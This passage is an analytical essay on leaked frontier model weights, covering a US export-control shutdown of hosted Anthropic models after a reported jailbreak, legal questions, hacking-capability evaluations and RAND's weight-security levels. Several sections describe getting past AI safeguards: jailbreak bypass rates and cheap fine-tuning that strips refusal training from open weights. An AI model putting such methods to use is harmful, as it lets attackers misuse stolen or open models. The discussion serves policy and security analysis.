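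If those tests are right, the shutdown took very little away from attackers. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only what the Amazon researchers had demonstrated. An official who knew that Fable 5 was Mythos 5 behind filters might reasonably have worried about what a better jailbreak would expose. Commerce doesn't seem to have published any assessment that would settle the question.

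After two weeks of talks, Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He withdrew the controls on both models in a letter dated 30 June and quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. Every user of the hosted model got the filter, whether they wanted it or not.

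### Why one letter was enough

Anthropic could comply because every request to the models passed through computers run by Anthropic or a known partner. Customers could also reach Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so those companies' machines may also have held the weights. Even then, Anthropic would have had only three other companies to contact, which was feasible on a Friday evening.

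If someone had posted the weights as a torrent on 10 June, Lutnick could have sent the same letter, and Anthropic would have shut down the same service. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware would have kept using the model, without the separate filters that Anthropic runs alongside it. Customers of the official service would have lost access, including the partners who were using Mythos 5 to find and fix vulnerabilities. A shutdown after a leak could therefore leave defenders worse off than attackers. Even without a leak, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

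Commerce could also write to Hugging Face, GitHub and the large American cloud companies about a leaked model. That might remove the easiest places to get or run it, as Meta's notices did with LLaMA, but it would again only suppress the model.

The June shutdown wasn't a perfect recall either. Users kept whatever they had obtained from the models in the first three days, including any vulnerabilities they had found, but they could no longer use the models to get more.

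A government can also reverse a shutdown. If the order was a mistake, users lost 19 days of access, whereas a mistaken release of weights is permanent. This is a good reason to keep the most dangerous models hosted and to give some public body the power to order their withdrawal. But officials may be tempted to use that power on weak evidence, because they can undo the order later.

### Whether an answer is an export

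Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce regularly sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. Lutnick's letter was the first to cover every foreigner in the world.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a power to require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for the concern about military intelligence, but knows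 of no precedent for extending the restriction to people from every other country.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under the export rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt isn't a release, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. Commerce said in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to technology doesn't count. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software isn't an export. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought existing law didn't cover it, though Congress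 sometimes legislates just to remove a doubt.

The government could reply that a user who asks enough questions can copy a model's abilities by distillation, so access amounts to a slow release. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this with compiled software. Someone can sometimes work out a program's source code from its compiled form, but giving the compiled form to a foreigner in the United States still isn't a deemed export under the rules. I find the comparison persuasive for foreigners inside the country, but less helpful for users abroad, because sending a controlled program overseas is an export even in compiled form.

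Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for building certain hacking tools, might themselves be controlled technology. But most answers have nothing to do with hacking, so a ban on all foreign access would make sense only if Fable 5's filters couldn't be trusted to stop the dangerous ones. Whether they could depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

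Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never need to rule.

Rozenshtein calls model weights the "cleanest fit" for export control because a person who receives them has received the technology itself. Commerce therefore has much clearer legal authority over leaked weights than over hosted access, even though an order stopped hosted access within hours and could do far less about a leak.

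### The 2025 rule on model weights

Commerce had already tried to control weights directly. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, its Bureau of Industry and Security announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which added the weights of some advanced closed models to the list of controlled technology. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. A common estimate for a language model is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters and trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens:

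6 × (65 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ operations

That is about 180 times too small, so the rule wouldn't have covered LLaMA even if Meta had kept the weights closed.

A company would have needed a licence to send covered weights to any country. According to the National Law Review, Commerce expected to approve exports to a group of allied countries and refuse exports to other countries. Permanent employees of companies based in the allied countries could have worked with the weights in the United States without a licence, which would have avoided much of the trouble the Fable letter caused for Anthropic's foreign staff.

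The rule also set security conditions for storing advanced models abroad, as the law firm Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) describes. This was an early attempt to require companies to protect weights before a theft. But export law governs where technology goes and who receives it, so a developer that kept poorly secured weights in an American data centre seems to have been largely outside these conditions.

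Companies had 120 days from publication to comply with most of the rule. In May 2025, just before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The explanation, quoted in Just Security, was that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". A year later, Mayer Brown described a policy of not enforcing the rule, so the formal repeal may still have been unfinished. Either way, Commerce had no working general control on weights when it wrote to Anthropic.

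Such a control could still help after a theft. Prosecutors could charge a thief who sent the weights abroad with an export offence, and US law also punishes people who knowingly store or pass on illegally exported items. American hosts would then have a strong reason to remove copies, without anyone having to decide whether copyright protects weights. The government could also act when the owner had lost interest, as Mistral apparently had with Miqu. But the control wouldn't stop an unidentified person from keeping a copy at home.

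### Whether a leak counts as publication

Even this help might disappear once the weights were on the open internet, because the export rules don't apply to published technology. Under the current regulation, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is published when someone has "made [it] available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The listed examples include posting it on a public website. The definition doesn't mention who posted it or whether they had permission.

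If the rule is read literally, a thief could free stolen weights from export control by posting them as a torrent. The *Netcom* court reached a similarly uncomfortable result about trade secrets that strangers had posted online.

The best argument against the literal reading rests on the words "without restrictions". The owner never agreed to let anyone share the file, and a thief has no authority to agree on the owner's behalf. A judge might also be reluctant to let someone escape export law by breaking another law. But the regulation's examples all concern whether the public can get the material, and a stranger can download a torrent without restriction.

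The regulation's exceptions favour the literal reading. They keep some encryption software under control after publication, along with computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun or its frame, but Commerce has written no such exception for weights. I wouldn't be confident of either answer until a court or Commerce addresses the question.

The order of events could matter too. A thief who sells the weights to a foreign buyer in March and posts them in April exported them while they were still unpublished, so the later posting shouldn't excuse the sale. The thief would have a better defence if the posting came before the sale.

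The 2025 rule kept the exclusion for published weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule also exempted closed models trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open-weight model. There is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download an equivalent. But if a leaked frontier model counted as open-weight, a single theft might have lifted the controls on other companies' models as well.

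Commerce could close this gap by adding weights to the exceptions. A host or reseller would then clearly need a licence to pass a leaked model on to foreigners.

### A shutdown without a public process

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other departments hadn't reviewed the Fable decision and that the law didn't require them to. He explained that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the process used for licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, but he wouldn't say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

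Kessler's answer may cover only part of the letter's legal basis. Two Democrats and two Republicans had asked Lutnick about the other part in June, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5* (2026). They pointed out that the statute on emerging technologies has its own requirements for public notice and consultation between agencies, and asked why Commerce thought it could bypass them. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

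There is a reasonable case for acting before explaining, because if a jailbreak really had given an attack tool to anyone with an account, weeks of public consultation would have defeated the purpose. But the government can act quickly without keeping its reasons secret for long. Even a surprise seizure under the Defend Trade Secrets Act needs a judge's findings and normally leads to a hearing within a week. Lutnick's order involved no judge, gave no reasons and had no end date, and it affected far more people than the seizure of a laptop would. Anthropic held that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in statute.

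Anthropic had particular reason to distrust an unexplained order. In February and March, during a dispute over military uses of AI, the administration had called the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the record of evidence offered to justify those measures "slim".

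That ruling concerned the earlier measures, and no court has found that the Fable letter was retaliation. The Amazon report was real, and Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic changed its filters. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Still, an official who wanted to punish a company could have sent the same letter, and outsiders would have had no stated reasons to check.

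Officials may not need to order many more withdrawals, because the threat of one may be enough to make developers cooperate. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government new models before release. When asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler told the committee that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

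Since the shutdown, a business that depends on a hosted American model has had to plan for losing it overnight. One way to do that is to download an open-weight model, possibly a Chinese one, that nobody can switch off. If many businesses do this, careless withdrawals of hosted models will leave fewer people using models that can be withdrawn.

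## What a leaked frontier model would put into circulation

LLaMA and the other models whose weights have leaked were too weak to give serious help with a large-scale attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose release began in September 2026, are far more capable, especially at breaking into computers. Both are hosted models, so their developers can still restrict them or switch them off, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 in June. If someone published the weights of either one, strangers would get the model without most of its safeguards. The harm would depend partly on how soon another developer would otherwise have published an equivalent.

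### Evidence on hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and later upgraded to Mythos 5. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a deliberately flawed system and find hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. AISI said that two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks (quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*).

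AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts a month later. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

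These ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended company's network, because nobody is watching and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. If failure has no consequences, a model with a 30% success rate has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. But in a company with a competent security team, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders and spoil the other four.

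The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 multi-stage attack scenarios in tests by Irregular, an outside security firm. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed 3 of 13 at least once, though the two tests weren't identical. In September, OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety framework.

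The most relevant test for a leak is one with the developer's safeguards switched off. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested leading US models that way when they evaluated Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards turning each of 41 software flaws into a working attack. The flaws were all found since 2023 in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The Decoder reports that the leading US models averaged 76.2%, while Kimi K3 couldn't manage the hardest levels. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) judges Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the most recent frontier models.

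### Evidence on biology

Much less is public about biology, partly because nobody can safely test whether a model helps someone make a weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 concludes that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But Anthropic judged that the model hadn't crossed the company's CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic sets this threshold and decides whether a model has reached it, as OpenAI does with its "Critical" level.

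The best experiment on beginners found no clear effect from access to AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, who attempted a series of tasks relevant to producing a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the main series, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

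This is somewhat reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but only nine people finished in total, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It is also weak evidence about Mythos 5, which came out about a year later, and about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills the novices lacked. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. So the case for treating a leaked frontier model as dangerous is currently much stronger for hacking than for biology.

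### Which safeguards survive a leak

Most of the safeguards on a hosted model aren't in its weights, so a stolen copy of the weights wouldn't include them. When someone asks Claude Fable 5 about a sensitive cybersecurity topic, for example, Anthropic routes the question to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

| Safeguard | Where it works | After a leak |
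|---|---|---|
| Filters that block or reroute risky requests | Software around the model | Stays behind |
| Monitoring for misuse | The developer's records of requests | Stays behind |
| Vetting customers and banning accounts | The developer's service | Stays behind |
| Refusal training | The weights | Goes with the copy, but further training can remove it |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | The weights, as missing knowledge | Goes with the copy; harder to undo, because the holder has to supply what is missing |

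Stealing Anthropic's publicly available product would be as bad as stealing the restricted one. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model and differ in their safeguards, so a thief who took one would have something close to the other. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version. Its *System Card* (2026), published in September, describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards.

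Refusal training is the main safeguard a thief would have to remove, and removing it is cheap. Anthropic's researchers tried this on GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can alter. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* puts the cost at about $4,400, for roughly 2,200 hours of processor time. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost nearly 18,000 times as much. Before the change, GLM-5.3 had refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Afterwards, it refused only about 6% of them. It scored as well as before on tests of scientific ability and only a few per cent lower on some cybersecurity tests.

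Anthropic sells a closed competitor to GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial reason to show that open-weight models are unsafe. But other testers have found much the same. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered the institute's tests of two other open-weight models, and that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 didn't refuse any of the offensive tasks it was given, even without modification.

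Anthropic and OpenAI may train refusals into their models more thoroughly, so that a thief would have to spend more to remove them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, with the 100% figure coming from the altered version, and never worked on safeguarded Claude models. But those Claude models were hosted with their safeguards running, so the result tells us little about a stolen copy that someone has retrained. Even if removing Claude's refusals cost a hundred times as much, a government or a successful ransomware group could pay the $440,000.

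### Whether an equivalent would soon be public anyway

A leak may matter less than these results suggest, because open-weight developers are only months behind. If anyone will be able to download an equally capable model by next spring, a thief who publishes the weights this autumn only makes that capability available sooner. On this view, a developer could spend a fortune on security and delay public access by only half a year.

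Several organisations have estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of general capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better. It then averaged the gaps between the two dates. A stricter version of the test required the open-weight model to score higher than the closed one.

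AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on its cyber ranges. The Straits Times reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, made its own estimate for GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate Epoch index for cybersecurity.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag behind closed models |
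|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, best open-weight model | 4 months; 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| NIST | Cyber capability, GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Barry | Cyber capability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag in cyber capability has been shrinking. AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag in general capability shows no such trend, since Epoch's previous estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

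GLM-5.3 is probably the best example for the view that leaks matter little. When Anthropic ran it on ExploitBench, it produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. A difference that small could easily be chance. On 100 harder tasks from Anthropic's own collection, GLM-5.3 completed 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in February, completed none. So if someone had stolen Mythos Preview in April, by September they would have had little advantage at this kind of work over anyone with an internet connection.

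### What defenders would lose

The months before September were valuable, though. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. On 14 August, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, so they were due around 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview's weights had leaked on the first day, attackers would have been looking for the same flaws throughout those 143 days.

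Finding a flaw does not protect users until they receive a fix. WannaCry spread around the world two months after Microsoft had released a patch. A capable model makes such delays more dangerous, because an attacker can use it to work out the flaw from a published fix and then attack people who haven't received the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users.

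A leak also gives the model to defenders, including thousands of companies that Anthropic hadn't invited to join Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge this benefit for GLM-5.3. But a developer can give defenders access to a hosted model without giving attackers access too. If Glasswing was too small, Anthropic could have enlarged it.

The published estimates may also understate how much time a thief would gain. They measure the lag from the day a closed model is released, but developers have the weights before then. If a thief took a model two months before its release and the lag was four months, attackers would have it six months before an open-weight model matched it. Epoch also leaves out models without enough public test results, and the leading companies sometimes don't release their most capable models. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones,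 perhaps because their developers concentrate on improving public scores, so public tests likely make the lag look shorter than it is. AISI notes a smaller bias that makes the lag look longer, since it didn't try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models.

A leak might also shorten the lag between frontier models and open-weight ones. Developers of open-weight models could study, fine-tune or distil the stolen model, much as people built on LLaMA in 2023. Some would avoid doing so for legal reasons, but others might not. The next few open-weight models would then arrive sooner, in addition to the stolen model being available early.

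### Abilities that might not become public

The lag averages four months but varies by ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 on cybersecurity. Kimi K3 and another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, failed all the tasks on which GLM-5.3 scored 4%. Someone who wanted Mythos Preview for those tasks could therefore have waited for GLM-5.3, but most other open-weight models wouldn't have been a substitute.

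None of these estimates covers biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities. The lag could be much longer for biology. A developer planning an open release has good reason to leave the most dangerous biological material out of the training data, and that knowledge is in less commercial demand than programming skill, which also helps with hacking. A leaked closed model might then be the only publicly available model with a particular biological ability for several years.

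Developers may also decide not to publish their most dangerous models. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai used a two-week delay to test and strengthen its controls. This suggests that the company takes the problem somewhat seriously. In Epoch's data, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Meta's Muse Spark are available only as hosted models, although both companies have published the weights of other models. They may have withheld these weights for commercial reasons, but doing so still prevents attackers from simply downloading them.

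This restraint has to be nearly universal to work. If five developers can build a model with some dangerous ability and four keep theirs closed, the fifth can still make that ability available to everyone. Z.ai eventually published GLM-5.3. So the argument that a leak changes little is fairly strong for abilities that at least one capable developer is willing to publish, such as writing browser exploits. It is much weaker for abilities that every capable developer would withhold.

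### Who could run the model

Another reason to worry less is that a very large model needs expensive hardware. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many parameters Mythos 5 has, as *Behold Mythos!* notes, so any calculation needs an assumption. Suppose it has a trillion and the weights take up 1 terabyte. To run at full speed, the model has to fit in the memory of AI accelerators, the specialised chips used in data centres. A current type has 141 gigabytes:

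1,000 ÷ 141 ≈ 7.1, so the weights need eight accelerators

Eight chips have 1,128 gigabytes in total, which leaves 128 for working memory. The model uses working memory to keep track of the text it is processing, and needs more for long tasks or several tasks at once. A server with eight of these chips probably costs several hundred thousand dollars new, so hardly any of the 4chan users who downloaded LLaMA would have one at home.

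People who don't own the hardware to run an altered GLM-5.3 could rent it. Anthropic's cost for altering the model works out at about $2 per processor-hour. At that price, eight processors would cost $16 an hour, $80 for five hours, or $11,520 for a month of continuous use. Prices vary, and newer chips may cost several times as much. Still, Tom's Hardware's objection that running an altered GLM-5.3 well takes an enormous amount of computing power seems to apply mainly to people who want to use their own machines.

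An individual attack can also be cheap. AISI estimates that a long attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. In one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined known flaws into a working attack for $20.40, with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human work.

A thief who rents hardware risks having the cloud provider close the account. To avoid this, the thief can quantize the model so that it runs on less hardware. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 500 gigabytes and fit on four accelerators. Much of the model can also be kept in a computer's ordinary memory, which is far cheaper but slower.

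Even people with only a gaming computer may not have to wait long for similar abilities. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. These were different models, not compressed copies of the large ones. The finding concerned general performance, so hacking ability might take longer. A leak could shorten the wait by letting people distil the stolen model into a small one.

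The cost of hardware would probably keep most casual users from running a leaked frontier model for up to a year or so. It would be a minor expense for a ransomware group and no expense for an intelligence service that already has a data centre. Hardware would still limit how much they could do at once, since one server can run far fewer copies of a model than a developer's data centres can. But someone who can't afford to run the model today can keep the stolen file until the hardware gets cheaper.

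## RAND's security levels and what a developer would pay for on its own account

Since nobody can recall weights once they are circulating, a developer with a dangerous model has to stop people from copying it. The difficulty depends on the attacker, so in a 2024 report RAND set out five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the world's best-equipped intelligence agencies. Developers have good commercial reasons to pay for some of this protection. But they would bear only part of the harm from a theft, so they may turn down measures that would be worth the money for society as a whole.

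### The five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government specialists. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, estimated which attackers could use each one, and worked out what it would take to stop them. Each of RAND's security levels includes all the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the protections it adds |
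|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights kept only on servers, a log of every sensitive interaction with them, security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying difficult, approval by more than one person, a programme to detect insider threats |
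| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing (chips that shield the weights even while the model runs) |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, which uses RAND's categories, describes the attacker at SL4, the second-highest level, as a team of about 100 people with a year and up to $10 million. The attacker at SL5, the highest level, has about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. Leading states run more than 100 SL4-sized operations a year but only a handful of SL5-sized ones.

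The higher levels also require several independent layers of security, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer had a 10% chance of failing (an invented figure) and the failures were unrelated, an attacker would get through two layers 1% of the time and four layers 0.01% of the time. Real layers often share a weakness, such as an administrator who controls several of them, so an attacker's chances are probably higher. Good security in one place also doesn't make up for a gap in another, because a thief can take a less secure copy of the weights if there is one.

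Limiting outgoing data slows theft because model weights are large. At 1 megabit per second, copying a 1-terabyte model would take about 93 days, which gives a security team plenty of time to notice. But a hosted model also has to send out its answers. If a busy service produces a million tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each, it needs 32 megabits per second. A thief who could use all of that capacity could copy the model in about three days. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were very useful, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

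They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about how to stop the strongest attackers. Some believed SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether a developer must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most. RAND presents its lists of protections as a guide for security teams rather than a complete standard, which seems right given how little evidence there is about the top levels.

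### What SL5 would take

In 2024, RAND concluded that SL5 wasn't yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. It expected costs to rise significantly with each level. Sella Nevo, who led the study, later estimated in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and proposed that the government own them. A summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and development. Nobody seems to have published a reliable price for SL3 or SL4.

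The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants to make the top level possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could then adopt it within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) presents the group's first draft, which concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings and suitable chips.

The design keeps the weights in enclaves, each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Only software that the developer has tested and signed can run there. A physical limit on outgoing data should keep the weights in even if every other protection fails, and larger transfers have to go by encrypted drive. Only people with the highest clearance can enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and they have to work in pairs.

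Full isolation would suit a model that a company uses for its own research, but not a hosted model that millions of customers need to reach over the internet. RAND exempts models in public use from full isolation and calls for special hardware that would let them run more securely. Until somebody builds that hardware, a developer may have to choose between selling a dangerous model widely and protecting it at SL5.

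Other problems remain even for internal models. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They also doubt that anyone can secure long-distance connections between data centres against a state, which could make training one model across several sites impractical. Current AI chips also have security gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, still depend on the computer's main processor for some protections, and their commercial security doesn't cover physical attacks.

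Some of this work would benefit every developer, so no single company has much reason to pay for it. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts and officials for *AI Security Priorities*, which recommends public investment in measures that individual companies "cannot justify commercially". Three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, the security firm that tested GPT-6 Astra. They disclose that Irregular could profit from several of the recommendations, but that doesn't make the economic argument wrong.

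Even if a model's weights were perfectly protected, a thief could still reproduce its abilities by stealing the techniques used to build it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's levels to these techniques, which are harder to protect than weights because they exist in documents, conversations and people's heads. A thief who learns them still has to train a model, though, which takes time and a lot of computing power.

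### What developers have said about their security

Anthropic has made one of the more specific public claims about security. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had adopted more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. They included a limit on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. These controls resemble much of SL3, though Anthropic's own scale doesn't match RAND's exactly.

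Nevo criticizes the other leading companies' plans. He points out that Google DeepMind's framework recommended only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. At that level, a criminal syndicate or a dishonest employee might still steal the weights. He also says that OpenAI did not commit to any concrete security measure, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. He was describing documents from early 2025, so both companies may have tightened their plans since. A company's actual security can also be better than its published minimum.

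The most direct estimate of developers' security levels comes from *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker, who works on the SL5 standard, thought most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and a few might have started on parts of SL4. She said this was her own estimate and that the companies hadn't said so publicly.

Outsiders have little way to check a developer's security. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that AI companies face less rigorous outside scrutiny than many ordinary industries, and that most assessments rely on public information. It proposes audits that would cover the theft of models, with four levels of assurance. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but the paper says neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

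In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues in Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security lapses, which are not known to have involved stolen weights. Both companies replied, but Casar complained in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither gave all the information the members had requested. The companies have a fair reason to withhold some of it, since a detailed description of their defences would help a thief. A confidential audit would avoid that problem, as long as the auditor could publish a conclusion.

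### The record of weight theft

The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. This finding presumably concerns leading general-purpose models, since the NovelAI theft was public by then. RAND counts Mistral's Miqu as arguably a second irreversible leak after LLaMA, but people with authorised access seem to have leaked both models.

Former officials told a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July 2026 that AI companies had become prime targets for Chinese intelligence and that American counterintelligence hadn't kept up, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). The article reports accusations that Chinese companies have distilled American models, but it doesn't report any stolen weights.

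In letters dated 30 September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to get at their weights, and asked what security measures they had in place. Alper reported for Reuters, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that the companies didn't immediately comment. No answer seems to have become public in the week after the letters.

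The lack of publicly reported thefts is weaker evidence that none have happened than it seems, because the best thieves avoid notice. RAND reports that most advanced hacking groups go undetected for years, and security officials it interviewed said the public never hears about the vast majority of top-level state attacks. Levandowski wasn't a professional spy, and Waymo still took ten months to discover his download.

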